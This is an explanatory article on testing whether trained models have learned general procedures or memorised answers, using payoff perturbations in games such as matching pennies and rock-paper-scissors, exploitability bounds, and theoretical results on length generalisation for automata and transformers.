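# Changing payoffs and problem size to test what a trained model has learned

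## General procedures, memorised answers and deliberate changes to the test

Machine learning produces a model by adjusting many numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. No programmer writes the steps the model follows, so a correct answer is not enough to tell how the model reached it. The model may have learned a general procedure for solving that kind of problem, or it may have memorised answers to problems like those in its training data. Researchers try to tell which by deliberately changing a problem and checking whether the answer changes as it should. One such test, payoff perturbation, changes the numerical values assigned to the outcomes of a decision. Another measures size transfer, which is performance on matrices, mazes, puzzles or other problems larger than any in training.

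Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke gave a well-known version of this argument in 1982, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* retells. Someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 computes 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic proposes that this person has always used the plus sign for a different function, "quaddition", which equals addition for numbers below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Every sum in the person's past agrees with both functions. Kripke's sceptic was concerned with the meaning of words, but someone testing a network has a more practical problem and can partly solve it by posing the new sum. An answer of 125 rules out quaddition, though not a variant that differs from addition only from 1,000 onwards.

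### Three accounts of one correct answer

Suppose a model returns 59 for 34 + 25. It may have learned a general procedure, a computation that gives the right answer for every instance in a stated domain, including instances unlike those in training. For whole numbers, one such procedure is the schoolbook method of adding the digits column by column from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The model may instead have a memorised mapping, a stored link from particular instances, names or surface patterns to answers, such as from the text "34 + 25" to the text "59". This mapping does not use the quantities that determine the answer. Or the model may have a narrow procedure, a computation that is right on only part of the domain. For example, column addition without carrying works for every sum in which no column exceeds nine, including 34 + 25.

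The sum 68 + 57 distinguishes these accounts. Addition with carrying gives 125, and addition without carrying gives 115. If the model has only memorised answers and this sum is not among them, the result depends on whatever method it falls back on. The stated domain also matters, because a model that had memorised the sums of all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers would pass any test limited to two-digit numbers.

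Narrow procedures occur in real models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of a text, as they completed short calculations. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to produce correct answers, and most of these neurons respond to a simple numerical pattern. For 226 − 68, one neuron raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, other neurons raise the scores of answers that fit other patterns, and together these small increases favour 158. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that it is neither a robust algorithm nor memorisation. The finding applies to models of that period answering at once, without written working, when the numbers are small enough for a model to write each one as a single unit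 of text.

A model can also use a general procedure on some inputs and memorised answers on others. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes arithmetic models that had memorised noisy training examples but still computed correct answers to other problems. When the researchers reset certain neuron activations to their values from before the memorisation, the models lost much of their memorisation of the noisy examples, and their accuracy on held-out problems returned to 100 per cent. A finding that a model has memorised answers for one class of inputs may therefore not hold for another.

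### Training distributions and selected tests

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, for example, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on random games with two or three actions per player and whole-number payoffs from −9 to 9. A fresh game of this kind is new to the model but comes from the training distribution. Success on it is evidence against the crudest kind of memorisation but gives little evidence about whether the model has learned a narrow procedure. An out-of-distribution test uses examples drawn from a different distribution, such as games with five actions or with payoffs that follow a bell curve.

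Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, put this formally. Write h for the model and ℓ for a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. The out-of-distribution risk is the expected loss

R(h) = E[ℓ(h(x), y)],

where the problem x and its correct answer y come from the test distribution. The model generalises out of distribution if this risk stays comparable to its risk on the training distribution. Hashemi and colleagues then distinguish longer inputs with values in the familiar range, inputs of familiar length with values outside that range, and inputs that an adversary has slightly disturbed in order to cause errors. They regard success on unfamiliar values as the clearest evidence that a model has learned the rule and not a lookup table. For games this holds only if the correct answer moves along with the values. Multiplying every payoff by 100 takes the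 numbers far outside the training range and leaves the best strategies exactly where they were, so a stored answer would survive it.

Nie and colleagues accurately describe their experiments as "selected payoff-shift tests", since a test covers only one or a few of the possible changes. Even a game with two actions per player has four payoffs, which can rise or fall alone or together. A tester could also change the spread of the payoffs, the number of actions, the names of the actions or the layout of the page. Passing a test is direct evidence only about the changes it includes. Success within the training range is especially weak evidence about other changes. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) cites work by Klindt on networks that learned to add real numbers accurately over their training distribution without learning the exact rule of addition, and that failed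 to extrapolate beyond that distribution.

### Payoffs, equilibria and exploitability

Games suit tests of this kind because a tester can compute exactly what a change to the payoffs should do. Most of the work uses two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) describes such a game by a payoff matrix A. The row player picks a row i and the column player picks a column j, neither seeing the other's choice, and the column player then pays the row player aᵢⱼ. Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which gives each action a probability. A pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. If the row player mixes according to p and the column player according to q, the average payment is pᵀAq, the sum of the entries, each weighted by the probability that the players choose its row and column.

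A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by deviating alone. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, every finite zero-sum game has a value, a single number that is both the highest average win the row player can secure and the lowest average loss the column player can secure. Strategies that secure the value form a Nash equilibrium. Small games can also be solved by hand, because a player who mixes between two actions in equilibrium must get the same average payoff from both. Otherwise, that player would gain by choosing the better action more often. Each player's mix must therefore equalise the opponent's average payoffs from the actions the opponent mixes between.

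Exploitability measures how far a proposed pair is from equilibrium. The vector Aq lists the row player's average payoff from each action against q, so the most this player could gain by deviating is maxᵢ(Aq)ᵢ − pᵀAq. The column player, who wants to pay as little as possible, could gain pᵀAq − minⱼ(pᵀA)ⱼ. In the sum of the two gains the middle terms cancel, which leaves

exploitability = maxᵢ(Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ(pᵀA)ⱼ.

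Neither gain can be negative, so the total is zero exactly when both are zero, which happens only at a Nash equilibrium. Work on game-solving algorithms, including *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2025), calls this total the duality gap. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) uses half the total, and Nie and colleagues divide the total by twice the range of the payoffs. When a game has several equilibria, exploitability is zero at all of them on any of these scales, whereas comparing answers with one stored solution would mark other correct answers wrong.

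### Matching pennies with one payoff changed

In matching pennies, each player secretly chooses a side of a coin. The row player wins 1 if the sides match and loses 1 if they differ, so the payoff matrix is [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each side half the time. This game is nearly useless as a test question because the answer appears in any introduction to game theory, and the uniform baseline, which plays every action with equal probability regardless of the payoffs, also produces it.

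Raising the payment for a match on the first action from 1 to 2 changes the matrix to [[2, −1], [−1, 1]]. If the column player chooses the first action with probability q, the row player averages 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1 from the first action and −q + (1 − q) = 1 − 2q from the second. The two averages are equal when q = 2/5. The matrix is symmetric, so the row player also chooses the first action with probability 2/5. The value of the game is 1/5.

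A pair that still plays 50/50 gives Aq = (0.5, 0) and pᵀA = (0.5, 0), so its exploitability is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The average payment is 0.25. The row player could gain 0.25 by always choosing the first action, and the column player could save 0.25 by always choosing the second. On the scale that Nie and colleagues use, 0.5 becomes 0.083, which is below their pass mark of 0.10, so the old answer can pass under a tolerance meant for approximate answers.

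The larger prize makes the first action *less* likely in equilibrium, although most people would guess the opposite. If the row player follows that guess and always goes for the larger prize while the column player stays at 50/50, the pair has an exploitability of 1.5, three times that of a pair in which both players stay at 50/50. A poor score on a changed game therefore does not prove memorisation, since the row player's heuristic depends on the payoffs and still scores worse than the uniform baseline.

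When the players have separate prizes, a single edit can change the answer for only one of them. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, used a version of matching pennies in which the row player's prize for one kind of match is two, four or eight times a base amount. As the prize grows, the row player's equilibrium mix stays at one half, while the column player's probability of the action that allows this match falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8. Foster also read a sample of language models' replies. All 16 from Gemma 4 calculated the equilibrium mix and then argued for one definite action. The result of a test can therefore depend on whether the tester scores the probabilities a model states or the actions it picks.

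The phrase "payoff perturbation" has an unrelated use in the literature on learning in games. In *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) add a term to each player's payoff function during learning to make the algorithm settle at an equilibrium, not to test what a trained model has learned. The term's strength depends on the distance from a reference strategy that the algorithm resets from time to time.

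### What each account predicts

An answer-preserving change leaves the correct answer the same or only relabels it in a known way. For example, adding 5 to every payoff leaves the answer the same, and swapping the two rows only swaps the row player's two probabilities. An answer-changing change makes the old correct answer wrong. The table shows what each account predicts for a model that solves ordinary matching pennies.

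| What the model learned | Answer-preserving change: add 5 to every payoff | Answer-changing change: raise one payoff from 1 to 2 | Larger instance: three actions per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| General procedure | Stays at 50/50 | Moves to 2/5 | Right at every size in the stated domain |
| Memorised mapping | Stays at 50/50 if the game still looks familiar; otherwise unpredictable | Stays at 50/50 | Right only if the larger game has a stored answer of its own, or by luck |
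| Narrow procedure | Right if the new game lies in the part of the domain that the procedure covers | Moves to 2/5 if the procedure covers the new game; otherwise wrong | Right where the special case still holds, wrong elsewhere |

The row for narrow procedures is the least definite, and an example shows why both kinds of test are necessary. Karlin and Peres give as an exercise the proof that every game with two actions per player has a pair of optimal strategies that are either both pure or both fully mixed, meaning that every action has a positive probability. This suggests a short method. The player looks for a saddle point, an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, and plays it if there is one. Otherwise, the player finds the probabilities that make all the opponent's actions equally good. This method never fails with two actions per player, so changing the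 payoffs at that size cannot distinguish it from a general procedure.

With three actions it can fail. Take this game:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Row 3 is always worse for the row player than row 1, so a sensible row player drops it. The column player then loses 2 every time by playing column 3, more than with either other column, so column 3 drops out too. The remaining game is matching pennies, so each player's correct probabilities are one half, one half and zero. The original game has no saddle point, and using the short method to equalise all three rows gives the column player "probabilities" of 1, 1 and −1.

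Changes that preserve the answer and changes that alter it work best as a pair. A model that always repeats its old answer passes every test of the first kind, and a model that reacts to any edit can look responsive on the second. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) gives a small example using school mathematics problems in several languages. Google's Gemini repeated its original answer for typically under 10 per cent of problems after the numbers were edited, and often for more than 95 per cent after a paraphrase, which is roughly the pattern a general procedure should give. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found the pattern of a memorised mapping in eleven leading language models of the time. They solved 25 famous logic puzzles almost perfectly, but on 149 altered versions they often gave the famous solution where it no longer fitted, and did markedly worse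 than people.

If a problem is edited so that its answer changes but the original method still works, a model that has memorised the method will pass. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote two new versions of each of 279 competition problems. Both versions have new answers, but the original method still solves the "simple" version and does not solve the "hard" one. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The chance that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are given a speaking order and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others, so the chance is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

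OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94 per cent of the originals, 95 per cent of the simple versions and 78 per cent of the hard ones. A model that had learned a narrow procedure would score this way, but the hard versions also require more difficult mathematics, which alone would lower the score. To separate the two causes, Huang and colleagues checked 20 errors by hand, and they attributed about 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors to memorisation.

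## How the correct answer responds when payoffs change

Before testing a model on a changed payoff matrix, the tester has to work out how the change affects the equilibrium. Some changes leave it unchanged or only relabel it, others move it slightly, and a few replace it with a completely different one. The size of the change is a poor predictor of its effect.

### Changes that preserve or reorder the answer

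Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them does not change a Nash equilibrium, because the player's best actions stay the same. The constant can even differ between the opponent's actions. If the row player receives 10 extra whenever the opponent picks the third column, the bonus is the same in every row, so the row player has no reason to switch. In a zero-sum game, however, the bonus comes out of the column player's payoff, which gives the column player a reason to avoid the third column. Keeping the equilibrium unchanged in a zero-sum game therefore requires adding the same constant to every entry.

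Tewolde (2021), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, proved that any other rule that rewrites each payoff separately changes the equilibria of at least one game. Cubing every payoff, for example, keeps the payoffs in the same order. It leaves ordinary matching pennies unchanged, since 1 and −1 are their own cubes, but in the version where one payoff is 2, it turns the 2 into 8 and lowers the equilibrium probability of the first action from 2/5 to 2/11.

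A general procedure returns the same strategies at every scale, whereas a memorised mapping may fail on an unfamiliar matrix of 700s and −700s. Predicting that an existing model's behaviour will not change also requires some assumptions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They point out that behaviour should stay the same only if the stated penalties are the agent's whole utility and the way the numbers are written has no influence. Their game is framed as a criminal interrogation, and that story stays the same as the penalties grow. The five commercial language models they tested changed how often they cooperated.

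Duan, Ma and Deng (2023) show in *Are Equivariant Equilibrium Approximators Beneficial?* that, for any number of players, reordering one player's actions reorders that player's equilibrium probabilities and leaves the other players' unchanged. In matching pennies with the payoff of 2, swapping the rows changes the row player's mix from (2/5, 3/5) to (3/5, 2/5), while the column player's stays at (2/5, 3/5). A mapping that stores probabilities by position would fail this test, but one that stores them by action name would pass because the names move with the actions, so the tester has to change the names as well.

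Even giving the moves new names may not show whether a model has memorised the answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2026) includes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which every relation is reversed, so that rock beats paper, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock. The equilibrium is still to play each move a third of the time, so a model that had memorised this strategy would remain correct without taking the reversal into account.

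Strict reordering tests can also penalise correct answers. Suppose two players each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium, both choosing the second is another, and mixing 50/50 is a third. Swapping the two actions for both players produces exactly the same matrix, so a solver that answers "both choose the first" will give the same answer after the swap. A strict test accepts only the relabelled answer, "both choose the second". Duan, Ma and Deng use this game to show that a solver whose answers always follow the reordering can find only the 50/50 mix, which gives each player 1/2 on average instead of 1. Checking the exploitability of each answer avoids the problem, because "both choose the first" has zero exploitability both before and after the swap.

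### Shifts, jumps and reversals

Take a game with two actions per player, payoffs a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, and no saddle point. Setting the row player's two average payoffs equal gives the column player's probability of the first action:

q = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d).

In matching pennies with the first payoff raised from 1 to 1 + t, the correct probability of playing the first action becomes 2/(4 + t). A model that has learned a general procedure will follow this curve, but raising the payoff by 0.1 lowers the correct answer only to about 0.488, so rounding would hide the difference from a memorised 0.5.

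*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games* (Balcan and Braverman, 2010) studies games with this kind of stability, in which small payoff changes do not make the equilibria fluctuate wildly. In such games, an approximate equilibrium is also close to a true one. This may not hold in other games. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives a simple example, the payoff matrix [[0, ε], [−ε, 0]], where ε is a small positive number. Each player does better with the first action whatever the other does. Reversing every sign makes the second action better for each player. No payoff changes by more than 2ε, but the only correct answer switches from one pure strategy to the other, so a correct solver's output has to jump.

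Duan, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Is Nash Equilibrium Approximator Learnable?*, give an example in which the players have separate payoffs. Raising one of the row player's payoffs from just below 0.5 to just above it makes that player switch rows, which raises the column player's equilibrium payoff from 0.5 to 1.

Larger reversals make better tests, provided that the old answer is now wrong. Georgousis and colleagues turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game about whether to trust a partner. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 4, mutual defection pays each 2, and if only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does. Exchanging the 4s and the 6s makes cooperation the better reply to a cooperator, but defection is still the better reply to a defector, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium.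 A model that had memorised "defect" for both players would therefore have an exploitability of zero in the new game. If the payoff of a lone cooperator also rises from 1 to 3, cooperation becomes better in every case. Each defector could then gain 1 by switching, and a model that had learned a general procedure would switch, while one that had memorised the answer would still defect.

### How much a payoff change can cost an old answer

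A small change in payoffs may make the equilibrium jump, but it cannot cause a jump in the exploitability of a fixed pair of strategies. Let A and B be two payoff matrices of the same shape, let δ be the largest difference between corresponding entries, and let p and q be fixed strategies.

1. Against q, row i averages (Aq)ᵢ in the old game and (Bq)ᵢ in the new one. The difference is the sum of (aᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ)qⱼ over all columns j. This is a weighted average of numbers no larger than δ in size, so it is no larger than δ either.
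2. The row that was best in the old game has therefore lost at most δ, and the best average in the new game is at least maxᵢ(Aq)ᵢ − δ. Exchanging A and B gives the same limit in the other direction. The maximum moves by at most δ.
3. The same argument applied to the columns shows that minⱼ(pᵀA)ⱼ also moves by at most δ.
4. Exploitability is the maximum minus the minimum, so it changes by at most 2δ.

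In symbols, |exploitability in A − exploitability in B| ≤ 2δ. The bound does not depend on the number of actions, because the probabilities always sum to 1. A function whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input is called Lipschitz, and here the multiple is 2. Nie and colleagues prove the result in this form. Duan, Huang and colleagues had earlier proved a bound with the same factor of 2 for any number of players, measuring exploitability by the largest gain available to any one player instead of the total.

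A model that has stored an exact equilibrium of the old game has zero exploitability there, so if no payoff changes by more than δ, its exploitability in the new game is at most 2δ. Nie and colleagues divide exploitability by twice the new game's payoff range, so the limit becomes δ divided by that range. Under their pass mark of 0.10, a stored equilibrium will pass unless at least one payoff changes by at least a tenth of the range.

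Exploitability needs to be compared with the range of payoffs, because a change that looks tiny next to 1 can be very large within its own game. In the game with payoffs of ε and −ε, the old answer has an exploitability of only 2ε after the signs are reversed. The range is also 2ε, so exploitability divided by the range is 1 however small ε is.

### A solver that jumps and a theorem about fixed strategies

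Many solvers return a single equilibrium even when a game has several, which can also create jumps. If every payoff in matching pennies is multiplied by ε, the only equilibrium for any positive ε is still 50/50 for both players. At ε = 0, every payoff is zero and every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. Nie and colleagues note that solvers based on linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, commonly break such ties by returning a corner of the solution set. In this game, a corner is a pair of pure strategies, such as both players always choosing the first action. Each player's probabilities can therefore jump from (1/2, 1/2) to (1, 0), although no payoff has changed by more than ε.

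The exploitability of that pure pair rises from 0 in the all-zero game to 2ε in the scaled game. This equals the theorem's upper bound, so the factor of 2 cannot be improved. A solver that broke ties by choosing the most even mix would avoid the jump in matching pennies, but not the one in the sign-reversal game.

For a fixed pair of strategies, exploitability varies smoothly with the payoffs, whereas a solver's answer can change abruptly. Nie and colleagues used this contrast to motivate an experiment that compared training language models on a solver's answers with training them with exploitability as a reward. They call the theorem an "elementary design lemma" and state that it does not bound how well a trained model will generalise.

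The theorem's proof holds p and q fixed. A trained model given the new matrix may return a different pair, and the theorem does not limit how bad that pair could be. It applies most directly to models whose answers do not change with the payoffs. The theorem therefore cannot be evidence that a model trained on exploitability has learned a general procedure.

Guarantees about trained solvers exist, but they need stronger assumptions. Duan, Huang and colleagues prove that a solver's average exploitability on new games approaches its average on the training games as the number of training games grows. Their proof assumes a fixed number of actions, a limited class of possible models, and training and test games drawn from the same distribution. Perturbing payoffs to test a solver out of distribution violates the last assumption. Duan, Ma and Deng later make the same assumption about the distribution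 and leave shifted payoffs to future work.

### When a game has several correct answers

Ties also cause problems when a tester scores a model by its distance from a stored solution. For example, matching pennies can be given a third row in which the row player sits out and the payment is always 0. The column player must still mix 50/50, but the row player may sit out with any probability, as long as the other two actions remain equally likely.

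Suppose the stored solution for the row player is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is also exactly right. A model that gives the second solution differs from the stored probabilities by a total of 2/3. A model that answers (0.6, 0.4, 0) differs by only 0.2, but it is wrong, because a column player who always chose the second action would win 0.2 per round on average. Distance from the stored solution therefore ranks the wrong answer above the right one, while exploitability is 0.2 for the wrong answer and zero for the right one.

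Real solvers disagree in this way. In *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, Leal (2026) ran six solvers on matching pennies with a safe action of this kind. Five found the mix of one third each. The sixth, fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly responds to the opponent's average past behaviour, drifted to the edge of the set of equilibria. Leal then generated 180 less symmetric games. Regularised Nash dynamics, which pulls each strategy towards a reference strategy, found the most even equilibrium in every game where both it and the rival method CFR+ converged. CFR+, which averages its strategies over the run, settled on a less even equilibrium in 94 per cent of them. A model trained on one solver's answers and marked against the other's would therefore lose points even when its answers were correct equilibria.

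In *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022) regard non-unique solutions as unsuitable targets for training a neural network, so they add a rule that selects one equilibrium, such as the one closest to a chosen distribution. Duan, Huang and colleagues avoid having to select an equilibrium by training directly on how much a player could gain by deviating, which requires no stored solution.

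### Rock-paper-scissors with a larger prize

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie pays nothing. Georgousis and colleagues triple the payment when paper meets rock:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| Paper | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game treats both players alike, so its value is 0. If the column player uses all three actions in equilibrium, with probabilities r, p and s, each of the row player's actions must average 0:

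- rock: −3p + s = 0
- paper: 3r − s = 0
- scissors: −r + p = 0

The last equation gives r = p, and the first gives s = 3p. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, the equilibrium is (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) for both players.

As in the altered matching pennies, players choose the action with the larger prize less often. The prize makes paper more attractive, so an opponent has to play scissors more often to offset it. Georgousis and colleagues describe adaptation in this game as a shift towards "higher-reward actions", which is easy to misread as a shift towards paper. Paper is the best reply to an opponent who still plays uniformly, with an average gain of 2/3, but in equilibrium only scissors is played more often than before.

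Against an opponent who plays the memorised uniform answer, the row player's expected payoffs are the row averages of the matrix, which are −2/3, 2/3 and 0. The row player could therefore gain 2/3 by switching from uniform play to paper. The column player could gain the same amount, so the exploitability is 4/3. The payoffs run from −3 to 3, and dividing 4/3 by twice that range, or 12, gives 0.111. This is just above the 0.10 threshold, so the uniform answer fails. If the payment had only doubled, the same answer would have passed.

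| Payment when paper meets rock | Equilibrium (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of uniform play | Divided by twice the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 2/3 | 0.083 |
| 3 | (1/5, 1/5, 3/5) | 4/3 | 0.111 |
| 10 | (1/12, 1/12, 5/6) | 6 | 0.150 |

For a payment of k, where k is at least 1, uniform play has a divided score of (k − 1)/(6k). It starts to fail at k = 2.5, but its score never reaches 1/6, because increasing the payment also widens the range. When the payment is very large, the correct answer is to play scissors almost all the time. A threshold of 0.20 would still let uniform play, the memorised answer, pass at every value of k.

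A mark of 0.10 allows the two players to gain a combined fifth of the payoff range by deviating, which is very lenient on large random games. Nie and colleagues found that uniform play passed on a third of their games with eight actions per player and bell-curve payoffs, and on all 30 of those with twenty actions. Averaging over twenty random payoffs brings every row close to the same value, so a player gains little by switching. A tester can guard against this by scoring the old answer and the uniform baseline on every changed game and choosing games on which both clearly fail. The old answer scores 0.5 on the sign-reversal game, which makes that game better in this respect than the altered rock-paper-scissors.

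### Why invariance tests are not enough

An invariance test changes a game in a way that leaves the correct answer the same or only reorders it, then checks that the model's answer changes only in that way. Uniform play passes every such test, even on games where it is wrong, because rescaling the payoffs, adding a constant to them or reordering the actions leaves its equal probabilities unchanged.

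Comparing scores instead of strategies does not help. Adding a constant raises the maximum and the minimum in the exploitability formula equally, so their difference stays the same. Rescaling multiplies the exploitability and the range by the same factor, so the factor cancels. Reordering changes the order of the row and column averages but not their values. In rock-paper-scissors with the tripled payment, uniform play scores 0.111 before and after each change.

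Nie and colleagues used invariance tests to compare their trained language models' scores in this way, and found average differences below 0.06. Uniform play would have produced a difference of exactly zero. Such tests are still necessary, because a model with an exact general procedure must keep its exploitability at zero through every answer-preserving change.

A designer can also build the invariances into the network. The network that Marris and colleagues describe first shifts and rescales each player's payoffs to a standard form, and its layers treat every ordering of the actions and players alike. For two players with three actions each, a single training game represents 72 reordered versions. This makes training more efficient, but the network would pass tests of scaling, added constants and reordering even before training.

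## What small problems can prove about large ones

Any test of size transfer has a largest size, and a model that solves every problem up to that size may still fail at the next one, just as quaddition matches addition until the numbers reach 57. To rule this out, a tester needs some independent limit on what the model could be computing. Theorists have worked out which limits are enough, mostly for simple machines and small networks. In the best cases, they can name a size and show that any model within such a limit that is right up to that size is right at every size.

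### A learner that is eventually right

Much of this theory concerns rules that accept or reject strings of symbols. For example, one rule accepts a string of 0s and 1s if it contains more 1s than 0s. The size of a problem is the length of the string.

In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that goes through a list of candidate rules and returns the first one that fits the training data. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) restates his result for training data that contain every string up to some length, each with its correct label. Suppose the true rule is 100th on the list. At most 99 wrong rules come before it, and each has a shortest string that it mislabels. Once the training data include the longest of these strings, the learner has discarded every wrong rule ahead of the true one, and adding longer strings will not change its answer.

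The proof works for any set of rules that a computer can list and run, including every accept-or-reject rule that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can compute with fixed-precision numbers. But it does not establish how long the training strings must be, and the learner receives no signal when it has found the true rule. Chen and colleagues point out that even if ordinary training did find the simplest rule that fits, the necessary strings could be impractically long, in which case the model would seem never to generalise in experiments.

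### Length complexity

To put a number on the necessary length, Chen and colleagues define the length complexity of a class of rules F:

N(F) = the smallest n such that any two different rules in F disagree on some string of length n or less.

The threshold length for a class of rules is the shortest length at which training on every string up to that length leaves only one rule in the class that fits. If the training strings are shorter, two different rules can fit all the data, and any learner will be wrong about one of them. Chen and colleagues apply this definition to all rules up to a given complexity, and show that a learner that picks the simplest consistent rule never needs longer strings than the best possible learner.

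The clearest case is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and its current state and the symbol determine its next state. It accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. Chen and colleagues prove that, for an automaton with at most c states, knowing which strings of length up to 2c − 2 it accepts is enough to determine which longer strings it accepts.

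An automaton with five states can track whether it has read zero, one, two, three, or at least four symbols. If the first four states accept and the last rejects, it accepts every string shorter than four symbols and rejects all others. A one-state automaton that accepts everything gives the same results on strings of up to three symbols, but the two differ from length four onward.

Other pairs differ only on longer strings. One five-state automaton cycles through its five states and rejects strings of length 4, 9, 14 and so on. Another leaves its starting state for a cycle of the other four and rejects strings of length 4, 8, 12 and so on. They agree on every string up to length 7 and first disagree at length 8. That length equals 2c − 2 for c = 5, so the bound cannot be lowered.

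A counting argument shows why no pair takes longer than that. The two automata have at most 2c states in total. For a given length, two states belong to the same group if every string up to that length leads to the same verdict from both. At length 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Allowing one more symbol may split some groups, but if it splits none, no later step can split any. Since there can never be more than 2c groups, the splitting ends after at most 2c − 2 steps. If the two starting states still share a group then, the automata agree on all strings.

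An exhaustive check is therefore possible, but the number of strings to test grows quickly with c. For c = 5, the tester has to try every string of 0s and 1s up to length 8, which makes 2⁹ − 1 = 511 strings. For c = 20, the maximum length is 38, which makes 2³⁹ − 1, or about 5.5 × 10¹¹, strings.

The tester also has to know c. For any length N, an automaton with N + 2 states can accept everything up to length N and reject everything longer, so without a limit on the number of states, no finite set of test strings can rule out all such automata.

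### Rules for which no bound can be computed

Context-free grammars describe nested structures, such as brackets within brackets or the syntax of a programming language. For grammars up to any given size, checking every string up to some finite length is enough to tell apart any two that describe different languages. Chen and colleagues show, however, that no program can compute such a length from the size of the grammars. If one could, it could also decide whether two grammars describe the same language by comparing them on every string up to that length. Mathematicians proved decades ago that no algorithm can decide this in every case.

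Transformers have a similar problem. Theorists study them with C-RASP, a small programming language that models what transformers can compute. A C-RASP program counts how many symbols so far satisfy some condition and compares weighted sums of such counts. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and never more than four deep. The number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones must stay between 0 and 4 and end at 0.

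Chen and colleagues found bounds for two restricted kinds of C-RASP program:

- A one-layer program makes a single comparison between the number of 1s and the length of the string. If the whole numbers in the comparison are no larger than T, the necessary length is O(T²), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to T².
- A restricted two-layer program first makes K comparisons at every position, each asking whether 1s make up more than a certain fraction of the string so far. It then takes a weighted sum of how often each comparison came out true. Here the bound is T raised to a power proportional to K.

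These results left open whether a bound exists for all two-layer programs. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved that no computable bound exists. They showed how to turn any polynomial equation into a two-layer program that accepts at least one string exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. For instance, a string can encode the product of x and y as y blocks of x symbols each, and the program counts symbols to check that the blocks are equally long. If a length bound were computable, an algorithm could decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution by trying every string up to the bound. David Hilbert asked for such an algorithm in 1900, but none exists. This obstacle does not arise for Chen and colleagues' restricted programs, because they cannot compare a difference between counts with a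 constant, which the bracket program does with the number 4.

The impossibility result applies to transformers with two or more layers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, the step that combines information from different positions. Real hardware also rounds inside attention. For transformers that round everywhere, Yang and colleagues found a computable bound, but it is exponential in the size of the transformer, and they proved that no bound can be much smaller in the worst case. The bound is so large because two short programs can give the same answers on all but very long strings. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly one million a's is short, since one million can be written in 20 binary digits. On every shorter string, it gives the same answer as a program that rejects everything.

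Later in 2026, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues studied how many training strings are necessary, as well as how long they must be, in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*. Training on strings of exponential length had seemed to require a doubly exponential number of them. The paper reduced this number to a single exponential for two parts of C-RASP. It showed that a learner can learn from just the strings that have a short compressed description, such as "a repeated a million times, then b".

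Their result may also explain why transformers struggle to learn whether a string contains an even number of a's. A C-RASP program can check this if the number of a's has a fixed limit k, so the theory predicted that transformers would learn the task and extend it to longer strings. In experiments, they failed even with a limit of 50. Checking whether a string has more than k a's is much easier for them. The program for that counting task only has to contain the number k, whereas the program for evenness has to contain every even number up to k. As a result, the new bound on the number of training strings is polynomial in k for counting and exponential in k for evenness. This is an upper bound, so exponentially many strings are enough for evenness, but a transformer may need fewer.

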